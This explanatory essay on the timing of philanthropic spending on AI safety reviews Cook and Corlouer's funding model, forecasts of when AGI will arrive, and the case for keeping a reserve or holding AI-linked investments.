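The small exponents on spending mean that returns diminish steeply. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more new research, and doubling the influence budget gains only 15% more influence. Research goes out of date at 3% a year, while half of any influence disappears in under three years. The factor c falls over time because other groups compete for influence, eventually making it cost 50 times as much as it did in 2015.

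Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparedness increases, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. Cook and Corlouer multiply the chance of success at each date by the probability that AGI arrives then, apply a 2% discount rate for other disasters, and add up the results. They search for the spending schedule that gives the highest total. The table shows the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

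| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Shorter timelines always raise the spending rate, but a harder problem can raise or lower it. When the problem is hard and AGI is far off, early spending barely raises the chance of success, so the funder saves until it can spend enough to raise that chance substantially. When AGI is close, the funder has no time to save. The best schedule divides the money about equally between research and influence.

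Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. Compared with spending 4% a year indefinitely, the best schedule improves the chance of success by 39% at medium difficulty with a 2030 median, and by 12% with a 2050 median. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the gain is only 1.6%. These gains are proportional, so a 39% improvement would raise a 20% chance to about 28%.

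A higher discount rate, a faster-growing fund or less steeply diminishing returns would each raise the spending rate. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer meant the 2% discount rate to cover both existential risks other than AI and lesser catastrophes that would make the safety work useless. A commenter on the forum version called the rate far too high if it represents the existential risks. If it represented only those, 2% a year would imply an 86% chance of such a disaster within a century.

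The recommended rates fall when the inputs are uncertain. In a later simulation, Cook varied nearly all of them and looked for simple rules that worked well across many possible worlds. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best choice was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These figures are probably a better guide than the 30% in the table, though they rest on few samples.

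*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents an earlier model in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is likely soon. This differs from Cook and Corlouer's result partly because the earlier model gives some value to money left over at the end, whereas theirs gives it none.

The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook chose many of them after "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". One input, the money available to effective altruism, was soon out of date. Over half of the $32 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after they published. In their model, halving the starting money lowers the discounted chance of success from 32% to 22% and reduces the share that a funder should spend each year.

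Cook and Corlouer say the largest gap in their model is safety research that other people pay for. If universities, companies and governments do most of this research, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also leaves out strategic interaction between patient and impatient funders, so a donor with a small part of the total budget can't simply copy its spending rates.

### What the timelines of 2026 change

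In 2022, a median of 2030 was eight years away, and forecasters on Metaculus gave 2040. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. He gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between three and 100 years after he wrote the essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050.

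In the simple example, these forecasts lead to opposite choices. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years, or 4.4% a year. A fund growing at 7% would then have an expected £1.12 of usable money per pound after five years, so the donor should wait. Kokotajlo's median in March implied a 50% chance of arrival within four years, or 16% a year. The fund would then have an expected 66p per pound after four years, and the cost of safety would have to fall by 34% to make up for the loss.

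Cook and Corlouer's model implies faster spending than the simple rule does for the same dates. Ord's median is now about 12 years away, between the two earliest dates they considered, which at medium difficulty suggests spending between 12% and 30% a year. Kokotajlo's is closer than any date they considered. The model's results differ from the simple rule mainly because a sole funder with steeply diminishing returns should spread spending over the years, even when the fund grows faster than the danger.

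Shorter timelines also change Cotton-Barratt's comparison. Ord's forecast makes arrival before 2035 roughly as likely as arrival in the 50 years after that. Raising the ratio of these probabilities from 0.22 to 1, while keeping the other estimates from 2015, would make work aimed at early arrival 15 times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival in the first model and three times as valuable in the second. But those other estimates are old, and far more people work on AI safety now than in 2015.

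Ord doesn't conclude that everyone should hurry. A book takes about five years to write and have an effect. On his timeline, it has an 80% chance of being in time, so it loses only a fifth of its expected value. If a slow project like this would otherwise be twice as good as a quick one, it is still the better choice. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it too heavily. In an interview that Wiblin summarised in August 2026, Ord agreed that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but still favoured a balanced portfolio.

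### What a reserve could buy

A reserve is most useful if money will buy much more safety shortly before AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that donors might then be able to pay for AI systems to do safety research. Training human researchers takes years, but once an AI system can do the job, a donor can run as many copies as their computing budget allows. Using a reserve this way requires a period when AI is good enough to do safety research and people can still control it. Forethought expects that period to be longer if AGI takes longer to arrive.

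The research note compares scenarios in which AI fully automates its own research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, largely because a slower transition makes an extreme concentration of power less likely. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Experienced researchers may be able to do that because they can start work immediately. Donors probably can't, because there wouldn't be time to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars, and large donations may need organisations that don't exist yet. The estimates are rough judgements, but the distinction between money and labour is useful.

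A clear warning that AGI was close would also make a reserve more valuable. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a six-month warning in which funders could spend a tenth of their money raises the chance of success by 36%. But the possibility of a warning also raises the best rate of spending beforehand, because existing research and influence make last-minute spending more productive.

Donors can also choose investments that pay most if AI arrives soon. Shares in leading AI companies should do well if AI advances quickly, but could crash if progress stalls or competitors overtake them. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a pound does twice as much good if progress is fast, because fewer people have worked on safety. An AI fund turns £100 into £300 if progress is fast and £50 if it is slow, while an ordinary fund turns it into £140 either way. If each pound in the fast case counts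 twice, the AI fund is worth 325 on average and the ordinary fund 210.

That advantage disappears if the donor can't spend the money in time. If good projects can absorb only £140 in the fast case, the AI fund is worth 165 and the ordinary fund is still worth 210. The donor also has to sell the shares before the window closes, even though the largest gains may come at the end. A donor who holds AI shares therefore needs organisations that can use a lot of money at short notice, and building those organisations requires spending now.
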